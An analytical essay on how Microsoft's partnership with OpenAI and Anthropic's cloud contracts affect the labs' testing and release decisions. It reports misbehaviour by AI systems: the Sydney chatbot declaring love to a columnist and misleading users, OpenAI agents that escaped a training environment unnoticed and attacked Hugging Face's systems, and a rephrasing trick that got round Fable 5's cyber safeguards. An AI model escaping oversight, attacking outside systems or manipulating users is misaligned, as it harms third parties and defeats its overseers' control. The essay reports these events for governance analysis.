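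The little that outsiders know about the test's effects fits Campbell's view. Fortune (2023) found that a user in India complained about the behaviour of the chatbot, which Microsoft had code-named Sydney, in November 2022, months before it became famous elsewhere. Nobody has shown that the chatbot's reply came from GPT-4 rather than one of the older models. Mowshowitz sees a more lasting harm, because transcripts of Sydney's strange conversations entered the training data for later models. That is plausible, but the best-known transcripts date from the public launch in 2023, which would have produced them even without the Indian test.

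Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to hold back certain models until a joint board had reviewed them. One of the companies released a model before that review, which mattered mainly as a precedent because no public account describes any penalty.

### The Bing launch

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. The public learned that it ran on GPT-4 five weeks later, when OpenAI announced the model and Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using an early version all along (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March. The Bing launch was the second time Microsoft had given users access to an OpenAI model before OpenAI did.

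The chatbot soon gave users false information. In a long exchange with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, it also declared its love for him and insisted that he was unhappily married. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly in integrating its model into Bing, warning that it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange replies (The Tribune, *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*). Microsoft said it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release (Microsoft (2023), in a guide to the new Bing), had tested it extensively with OpenAI, and had asked experts to attack the chatbot itself in many rounds of testing. In its paper for the British summit, Microsoft also listed the cap on conversation length among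 its safeguards, but it had imposed that cap after the launch to fix a failure its testing had missed or underrated.

Pressure from executives may explain why Microsoft hurried. In October 2022 it cut a team working on the ethics of AI products from about 30 people to seven. John Montgomery, a vice-president, reportedly told the team that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were applying "very, very high pressure" to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. A team member asked him to reconsider, and he refused, citing that pressure. Microsoft closed the team in March 2023, according to The Decoder's account of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people doing such work over six years. A former member of the ethics team replied that the team had written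 rules where none existed, which the office would not do.

Senior managers also defended early release as a method. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, the vice-president in charge of consumer marketing, said that February, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Users do find faults that testers miss, but this doesn't explain why Microsoft needed to find them in February, against its partner's advice.

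Microsoft's weak position in search explains its behavior. Google dominated the market and Bing had a small share, so Microsoft had little profit to lose from a chatbot that replaced ordinary search, and much to take from Google. Although it was one of the largest companies in the world, it behaved like the newcomer in economists' models of innovation. In March it told firms that licensed Bing's search results not to use them in AI products that competed with Microsoft's chatbot, according to Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*.

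OpenAI put pressure on Microsoft too. Microsoft was still building its own chatbot when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it got a few weeks' notice. Some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing, while others thought Bing could learn from the public's reaction (Business Standard, *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, 2023). Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, later said that the board, whose job was to put OpenAI's mission above its sales, got no notice, unlike Microsoft (Lazzaro, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, 2024).

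### Disputed approvals inside OpenAI

OpenAI's managers had their own disputes over the joint board's reviews. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal reporter's book on OpenAI.

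A similar disagreement arose in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified on video that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a review by the Deployment Safety Board. Murati checked with the top lawyer, Jason Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, and then made sure the model went through the board anyway, AI Directory reported. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, telling the jury that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. If Murati was speaking of the same model, as the Wall Street Journal's account suggests, her testimony supports the charge that Altman misled colleagues but contradicts Molo's claim.

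Altman replied in court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). The board's brief dismissal of him in November 2023 is also weaker evidence on safety than some reports imply. NeuronFeed lists the Indian test among the concerns behind it, but the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that it was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development (Fortune (2024)). Both accounts can be true, because McCauley testified that directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, and the Indian test was one of the things he hadn't told them.

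Microsoft gave users GPT-4 early, but if Toner and Murati are right, OpenAI's chief executive also gave colleagues false accounts of what the joint board had approved or needed to see. These episodes make it harder to describe the partnership simply as one between a careful lab and an impatient cloud provider.

### The AGI clause

An unusual clause in the original contract between Microsoft and OpenAI limited Microsoft's licence and other commercial rights to technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the nonprofit's directors would decide when a system had reached it. The clause was meant to stop an investor from owning rights to such powerful technology.

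It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a reason to deny it. A declaration would free OpenAI from paying Microsoft a share of its sales, reportedly a fifth. If OpenAI sold $30 billion of products a year (an invented figure), declaring AGI three years before the payments were due to end would save it $18 billion. Microsoft would lose both the payments and its right to OpenAI's new models, and it had built much of its product range on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had no vote on whether to declare AGI, but it supplied OpenAI's computing and could have fought a declaration in court.

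Neither company earned anything under this clause by testing a model for longer. Because Microsoft could lose its rights at a time it couldn't predict, it had reason to put each model into products quickly and earn what it could while the rights lasted. The clause also gave OpenAI one more reason to reach AGI soon.

In December 2024, the press reported that the companies had privately agreed on a further definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. This made it much harder for OpenAI to declare AGI prematurely, but it also meant that OpenAI could leave the arrangement only by building systems that could earn that much.

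Another term of the deal directly affected a safety promise in OpenAI's charter. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and shares its values, and to help that rival instead. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, put this promise at the top of a list of safety demands during the 2019 negotiations, and Altman accepted it. Amodei later found that the deal gave Microsoft power to block any merger. In the New Yorker passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that Altman denied the provision existed and that Amodei then read it aloud. Altman does not remember this. Amodei now runs a competitor, so his account is not neutral. OpenAI could have helped a rival without merging, but a veto would still have let Microsoft block the most complete form of help, and Microsoft would have had an obvious financial reason to use it.

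### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and again in April 2026. The table lists the main changes.

| Term | Original deal | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | The nonprofit's directors | OpenAI, but an independent expert panel must verify it | Payments no longer depend on it |
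| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Only technology short of AGI | Until 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Only technology short of AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its sales | Until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, same percentage, with a cap on the total |
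| Computing | Microsoft as sole supplier until 2025 | OpenAI to buy a further $250 billion from Azure; Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal | Azure as main cloud; OpenAI may sell on any cloud |

The 2025 agreement gave Microsoft a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI's new corporation, worth about $135 billion. Microsoft's publicly reported investments in OpenAI had totalled less than $14 billion by the start of that year. Its revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, $24.1 billion, also exceeded that total, though this is before subtracting costs, including those of the expensive data centres behind it.

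The expert panel meant that OpenAI could no longer end its obligations to Microsoft by declaring AGI itself. But a verified finding of AGI would still have ended OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's rights to research methods, so OpenAI would have gained from persuading the panel and Microsoft from raising doubts. Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, would now survive AGI, and it no longer had to rush them to market for fear of suddenly losing them.

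Under the April agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Declaring AGI cannot shorten or lengthen the payments, so on this point the parties no longer have a financial stake in how AGI is defined. That seems a clear gain for safety, because people judging whether a system is dangerously capable can do so without also deciding who gets billions of dollars.

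The cap makes Microsoft more patient about delays only if the companies expect OpenAI to reach it before 2030. Suppose, again with invented figures, that OpenAI pays Microsoft a fifth of its sales up to a cap of $40 billion, which it reaches after selling $200 billion. If both companies expect OpenAI to sell $300 billion by 2030, a delay that costs $10 billion in sales postpones some of Microsoft's money but doesn't reduce the total. If they expect $150 billion, the same delay costs Microsoft $2 billion, because it gets no share of sales made after 2030. Once OpenAI reaches the cap, it keeps all of each extra dollar of sales instead of 80 cents, so it gains 25% more from each sale.

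Microsoft's shares in OpenAI have no end date, so they give it a reason to care about risks that would not affect its income from the revenue share. A disaster that ruined OpenAI's prospects in 2035, long after the revenue-share payments stop, would still lower the value of the shares. Microsoft's income from selling computing is the same whether OpenAI uses a chip to test a model or to serve customers. But at the pace of fiscal 2026, OpenAI would need more than ten years to spend $250 billion on Azure, and spending it faster would require much larger sales or more outside investment.

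David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and in the 2025 deal without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it lacked the money to pursue. Schizer said only that it could have had more. This argument about price leaves out a problem with the stake's size, which is that a charity with $200 billion in one company's shares has a lot to lose if it stops that company's next release.

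### Who can stop a release now

That charity, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI agreed to these powers in its October 2025 settlement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must also consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

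On paper, the committee is a stronger check than the Deployment Safety Board was, since it has a formal power to stop a launch and answers to a charity instead of a customer. Critics question its independence and resources. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the settlement's first year. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. One coalition complained in November 2025 that the committee consisted of a handful of part-time directors.

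In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they can verify. A halted release would be the clearest evidence of this kind, but a committee could also do its job by getting problems fixed before a halt is needed.

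Microsoft's power to delay OpenAI has shrunk. It no longer has a board observer, it cannot stop OpenAI from selling on other clouds, and its licence is no longer exclusive. It remains a major shareholder and can refuse to put a model into its own products. OpenAI must also ship new products first on Azure, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". This exception seems to deal with technical limits, and it is unclear what would happen if Microsoft could host a product but wanted longer to test it. Microsoft may be more willing to wait now that it develops its own models. It published a draft code of conduct for them in September 2026 (Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

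The companies appear never to have said what happened to the Deployment Safety Board. Neither the October 2025 announcement nor the April 2026 one mentions it. Microsoft can still release OpenAI's models itself until 2032, so the original reason for a joint review remains. The foundation's committee can hold back OpenAI's launches, but if the board has lapsed, Microsoft's use of a model that OpenAI has already handed over, as in the India case, would depend on terms the public can't see.

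In November 2026 OpenAI let staff from the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work on its premises to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The US government also asked OpenAI in 2026 to stagger the release of a new model because of security concerns, The Information reported.

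### Testing as the tie loosened

OpenAI's reported testing times got shorter as Microsoft's hold on the company weakened, which suggests that Microsoft was not the main cause of OpenAI's haste.

| Model | Reported testing | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | Sole cloud provider |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Main risk evaluations done in one week | Sole cloud provider |
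| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | No longer sole provider |

The Sun Journal reported that GPT-4o was the first major test of OpenAI's safety framework, and that staff compressed the testing into a week despite complaints from employees. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's long-term safety research, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat" to products. The figures for GPT-4 and o3 come from a 2025 Financial Times report, which City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations more efficient.

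The periods are not strictly comparable, because six months is roughly the whole time between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, while the week for o3 is how long particular testers had. GPT-4 was also a larger and less familiar advance than most later models. Comparing six months with a week therefore exaggerates the change, but testers who had worked through it thought it was real. One person familiar with o3's testing said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster" (Windows Central). That explanation attributes the change to customer demand rather than to Microsoft, and City AM likewise points to competition from Google, Meta and xAI.

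OpenAI also narrowed what it promised to test in April 2025, when it revised its framework to drop persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. That month, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. CyberScoop reported that when security researchers objected, the company replied that its framework covers a new release only if the release could plausibly cross a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Nothing in the public record connects either decision to Microsoft.

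During the years of exclusivity, OpenAI made some of the choices that left safety research short of computing power, and it seems to have made them alone. In 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new superalignment team, which was to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%, and a researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest machines. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept the better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Microsoft owned the machines, but OpenAI had told Britain's competition authority that it alone divided its resources between research, safety and products, and if so, it can't blame Microsoft for this decision.

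The events of 2026 seem to support the same conclusion. By that October, OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams in about two years, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, including the Preparedness team, which studied severe risks. In July, soon after OpenAI closed that team, a group of its AI agents escaped from a training environment unnoticed and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Microsoft's exclusive licence had ended three months earlier, but a joint review before release would probably not have prevented the attack, because the agents were still in training. OpenAI afterwards disclosed other incidents, asked California for stricter rules and brought in the outside assessors. Public alarm and official investigations seem more likely to have caused that caution than anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

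This comparison doesn't entirely rule out the possibility that cloud ties weakened OpenAI's safety incentives. Its relationship with Microsoft became less exclusive, but the sums of money grew. OpenAI went from depending on one cloud provider to owing very large bills to several, and it also took investment from Amazon, so the need to increase sales quickly may have replaced any pressure from Microsoft. Rivals also caught up during the same years, which would have pushed any lab to hurry. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money to build safe and powerful AI. If he is right, OpenAI might have been able to test its models for as long as it liked without a partner like Microsoft, but those models would have been far weaker.

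## Anthropic and its cloud suppliers

Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whereas OpenAI relied on a single cloud provider in its early years. Each of Anthropic's three suppliers sells it computing power, owns part of it and buys its models. Most of the terms were secret until Anthropic decided to sell shares to the public, when American law required it to file a prospectus describing its finances, contracts and risks for investors. Anthropic filed the first version on October 26, 2026, amended it three times in November and joined the Nasdaq on November 19.

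### Who can vote

Amazon and Google own a large part of Anthropic but have almost no say in shareholder votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, of which some carry a claim on profits and others carry only votes.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
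| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The founders' single share outvotes all the others on most questions, however much stock Anthropic sells later. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that when most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

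The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep profit from crowding out Anthropic's public purpose, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who teaches at Harvard. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, describes them as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

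The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is choosing directors. Anthropic gives it no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026)). The trust can also block some important decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal article published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). By 2023 it had a right to advance notice of certain board actions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). These powers are a weaker check on a particular launch than OpenAI's arrangement, under which a committee of the nonprofit can halt a release directly. However, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and the trust appointed both of its members, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official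 (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026)).

The trust's majority has also been less secure than it sounds. Shortly before the listing, it could elect four of seven directors but had left one of those seats empty, so the board could split three to three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie.

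An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms Anthropic had not published. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. If so, they are better placed to remove this check than Amazon or Google.

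Amazon may also own no more than 12% of Anthropic, and Google no more than 14.99%. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon holds $6.2 billion of old interest-free loans that were due to convert into shares but didn't, because the conversion would have taken it above 12%. Each investor can waive its own limit, so the caps do little to protect Anthropic from its investors. Their lack of votes protects it more, since any influence the cloud companies have over when Anthropic releases a model has to come through contracts and money.

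### Payments that fall due either way

Anthropic has made take-or-pay commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which it owes "regardless of actual usage," according to the prospectus quoted by Zinner. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can leave any of the contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, and it can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amounts and dates from the November 2 amendment. Dividing each minimum by the length of its contract in months gives the average monthly cost.

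| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Months | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | 88 | $1.38 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | 120 | $0.92 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | 80 | $0.56 billion |
| All three | $276.2 billion | | | $2.86 billion |

Actual payments will be less even than this average because they depend on when the data centres are ready. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month, so the three minimums average roughly half of its monthly revenue.

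A fixed bill of this size does little to push a lab with money in the bank to release models quickly. Suppose that a finished model would bring in $1 billion a month. If the lab waits a month to test it further, it loses $1 billion, whether it owes its suppliers $2.9 billion that month or nothing, because the delay doesn't change what it owes.

The form of the contract matters a little more than this suggests. If the lab paid only for the computing it used, and serving the new model took $400 million of computing a month, a month's delay would save $400 million, reducing its net cost to $600 million. Under a fixed commitment, the lab saves nothing by waiting unless it has other work for the chips. Anthropic clearly does. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under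 short-term contracts, which cost it much more than long-term ones. Holding back a model for testing would free chips for other work, and Anthropic might then rent less computing at the higher short-term price.

The same shortage also puts pressure on safety work, because when every chip is busy, a long series of tests either displaces paying customers or needs expensive extra capacity. Anthropic would face this pressure even if it owed its suppliers no minimum payment.

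### When the bills could force a launch

A fixed payment affects a release decision if the lab can't make the payment without revenue from the release. A company with one month's cash and no lender has to release whatever it can sell. Anthropic was far from that position at the end of September 2026, when it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay the three minimums for 46 months with no revenue.

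That test is too lenient, because the three clouds account for only 31% of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Its commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and data centres, and $69.8 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September. Its largest monthly bill may soon come from SpaceX, which owns the competing lab xAI. The capacity Anthropic is renting from SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all of it arrives, more than the average monthly bill from Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Either side can end that arrangement on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so Anthropic could drop it in a bad year, but it couldn't drop the others.

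Suppose instead that a long delay to its next models stopped Anthropic's growth for a year. At the third-quarter rate, it would take in about $68 billion. It would owe the $69.8 billion in computing commitments, and its other costs would be about $23 billion at the same rate, excluding a $2.0 billion noncash charge for donations. The shortfall would be about $25 billion, or less than a fifth of its cash. This estimate is rough because some computing costs may fall outside the commitments, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

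The listing added to the reserve by raising $81.3 billion, the most of any public offering so far (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, shows the company selling about 97% of the shares and existing shareholders selling the rest, so most of the money should have gone to Anthropic.

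Anthropic has also found credit easy to get. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the company's data-centre plans. Lenders provided much of it in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent for equipment. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% during a "breach period" under the contract, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

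Anthropic's fixed commitments to its cloud suppliers were probably not forcing it to hurry in late 2026, but they could later. The contracts run into the 2030s, and AI revenue could fall well before then if rivals cut prices or customers moved to cheaper models. Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments, so it would find it hard to hold back a model that was ready to sell.

### Funding that depends on sales

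Google has also agreed to provide funding that depends partly on Anthropic's revenue. In a March 2026 agreement, it bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Google can defer part of the further funding if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short of a target. Zinner puts the amount of that part at $20 billion, while Rijo writes that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. The targets are redacted in the published contract.

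This kind of funding affects release decisions differently from the minimum payments. Delaying a release to test a model lowers sales, which can also postpone the investor's money. The funding also lets Google, which owns a competing lab, choose whether to help when Anthropic falls behind.

How much a delay costs Anthropic depends on the gap between its sales and the targets, which Anthropic has said it has exceeded so far. Measuring sales over twelve months also softens the effect of any one delay. Anthropic took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a delay that cost it $1 billion in sales would lower the yearly total by less than 3%.

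Even missing a target would cost Anthropic little at present. If Google deferred $10 billion for six months and Anthropic borrowed the same amount at the 9% that Broadcom charges, the interest would be $450 million, or about two and a half days of revenue. Anthropic has more than $100 billion in cash, so it would not need to borrow. The sales it would lose by delaying a launch are a much stronger reason to launch than this clause.

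The clause would matter most if sales slowed. Anthropic would then miss its targets just as its fixed bills became harder to pay, and Google could withhold money when Anthropic most needed it. Each term is harmless while business is good, but together they could make delay very expensive in a slump.

Amazon, by contrast, has tied its further funding to computing capacity. According to Zinner, it has promised up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones. April's announcement gave the figure as up to $20 billion. Holding back a model wouldn't in itself make Anthropic miss a milestone, but the arrangement does reward Anthropic for growing, and adding capacity raises its costs.

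*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's minimum yearly payments equal about 4.1% of revenue at Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% at Microsoft and 1.5% at Amazon. These percentages suggest that none of the three needs the payments badly enough to press for a particular launch. Amazon has much more at stake as an investor. It valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion at the end of September, which is more than 21 years of minimum payments. Like Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, this holding gives Amazon a reason to fear a disaster, but it can also reward haste, because fast growth raises the holding's value.

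The founders are in a similar position. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and each has pledged to give away 80% of it. Their control of the vote protects them from outside shareholders who want faster growth, but they still have reason to care about the share price.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 offers a test of these pressures, beginning with a promise it gave up. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. Anthropic wrote that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than it could build the necessary safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay that quotes this passage, reports that employees told one critic more than a dozen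 times that the policy bound them to a mast. They meant that Anthropic had restrained itself in advance, as Ulysses did before he heard the sirens.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Critics took this as proof that the commitment had never bound the company. That November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the February decision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026).

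Anthropic argues that a slowdown won't do much good unless the whole industry slows down. Mowshowitz finds the same view in the prospectus, along with a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to help build better AI. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Some of this is probably because a prospectus has to persuade investors that the company will make money. But investors who bought shares on that basis would have reason to complain if Anthropic later stopped for a year, even though they couldn't outvote the founders.

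Anthropic's finances were much tighter in February than by the autumn. Its first-quarter revenue was about $4.7 billion, or $1.6 billion a month. The three cloud minimums, as they stood in November, would have come to nearly twice that. The company was arranging debt for its data centres, had already signed the Microsoft contract and was about to sign those with Google and Amazon. A lender would be unlikely to welcome a borrower's promise to stop developing its main product in certain circumstances. The timing fits the idea that dependence on outside money weakened the commitment.

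Competition could explain the change equally well. OpenAI and Google were close behind or ahead, and Anthropic would have lost customers by pausing alone, whoever owned its data centres. No published evidence shows that a supplier or lender asked for the change. Anthropic's reported reasons concern rivals, and a lab owned by a cloud provider could have made the same decision if it faced the same rivals.

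### Mythos and Fable

Two months later, in April, Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it was unusually good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. That decision is harder to explain if Anthropic's suppliers were pushing it to sell. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the danger was partly real. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

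Anthropic was signing its contract with Amazon in the same month, and had just signed the one with Google. It held back its strongest product while taking on more than $200 billion of minimum payments, by the latest figures. Revenue still more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. The restriction also had advantages for Anthropic, which was short of chips and may have had trouble serving a large new model to everyone. News that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. Even so, a company desperate for sales would probably not have restricted the model.

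On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the company took Fable 5 and its companion Mythos 5 offline because the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them.

The order reportedly began with Amazon, whose researchers tested Fable after its launch and found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes media reports that Amazon took the finding to the White House. Some reports suggest that Amazon told Anthropic first.

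Amazon's motives are debatable. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, noted that Amazon sells rival models and competes with Anthropic, so it "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group thought a setback for the leader would hardly hurt Amazon. But Anthropic had supplied more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Amazon had valued its holding at about $74 billion in April (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*), and it also earned money by selling Claude. Because harm to Anthropic would also hurt Amazon's finances, it is more believable than the analysts allow that Amazon acted simply because the finding alarmed its researchers. Amazon may also have wanted to avoid blame if somebody misused a model it was selling.

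People also disagree about whether the flaw was dangerous. Anthropic called it minor and said competing models would give the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. Chris Wysopal, a signatory and the co-founder of the security firm Veracode, said such tricks are a permanent problem and the usual remedy is to tell the company and let it fix the flaw.

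Still, the episode is the clearest case so far of a cloud investor acting as a check on the lab it funds. Amazon had the expertise to find a weakness and seems to have been willing to report it even though this would somewhat harm its own interests. But it found the weakness only after the launch. Any right it may have had to see the model beforehand or delay it did not prevent the release. The eventual intervention depended on the government, which took the models away from defenders as well as attackers.

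Anthropic had resumed general sales by November 9, when it released Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields could apply for Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions. The company seems to have settled on selling its strongest public models to almost everyone while limiting access to their most dangerous abilities.

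### What a slower pace would cost

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, though he opposes a general pause. In November he published proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require labs to assess risks, let outsiders test their models and accept evaluators on their premises. Under the proposals, the government could block risky training, and a lab with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

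This wait would begin inside the lab, and Anthropic considers the matter urgent. It wrote in its first November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, which would trigger extra safety rules (Rijo). Its models already write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. The company told investors that misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers don't intend) could undermine that work and affect the training of later models.

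Anthropic could probably afford to wait 90 days on its own. It would owe the three cloud companies about $8.6 billion on average over that time, or 7% of its September cash, but it would owe that whether or not it waited. It could keep selling its existing models, and perhaps the new one too, and use the chips that would have trained a successor to run tests. Waiting would cost it money later if a rival used the three months to get ahead and took its customers.

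That supports Anthropic's claim that it needs its competitors to slow down too, and shows that its supply contracts aren't what stops it from acting alone. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to bring in the evaluators regardless but to leave the rest until the industry moves together. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules written by an established company would suit that company. A waiting period could protect a leader from weaker labs trying to catch up. But the leader would also lose the most time if AI is already speeding up its research, so it could have selfish reasons to support or oppose a waiting period.

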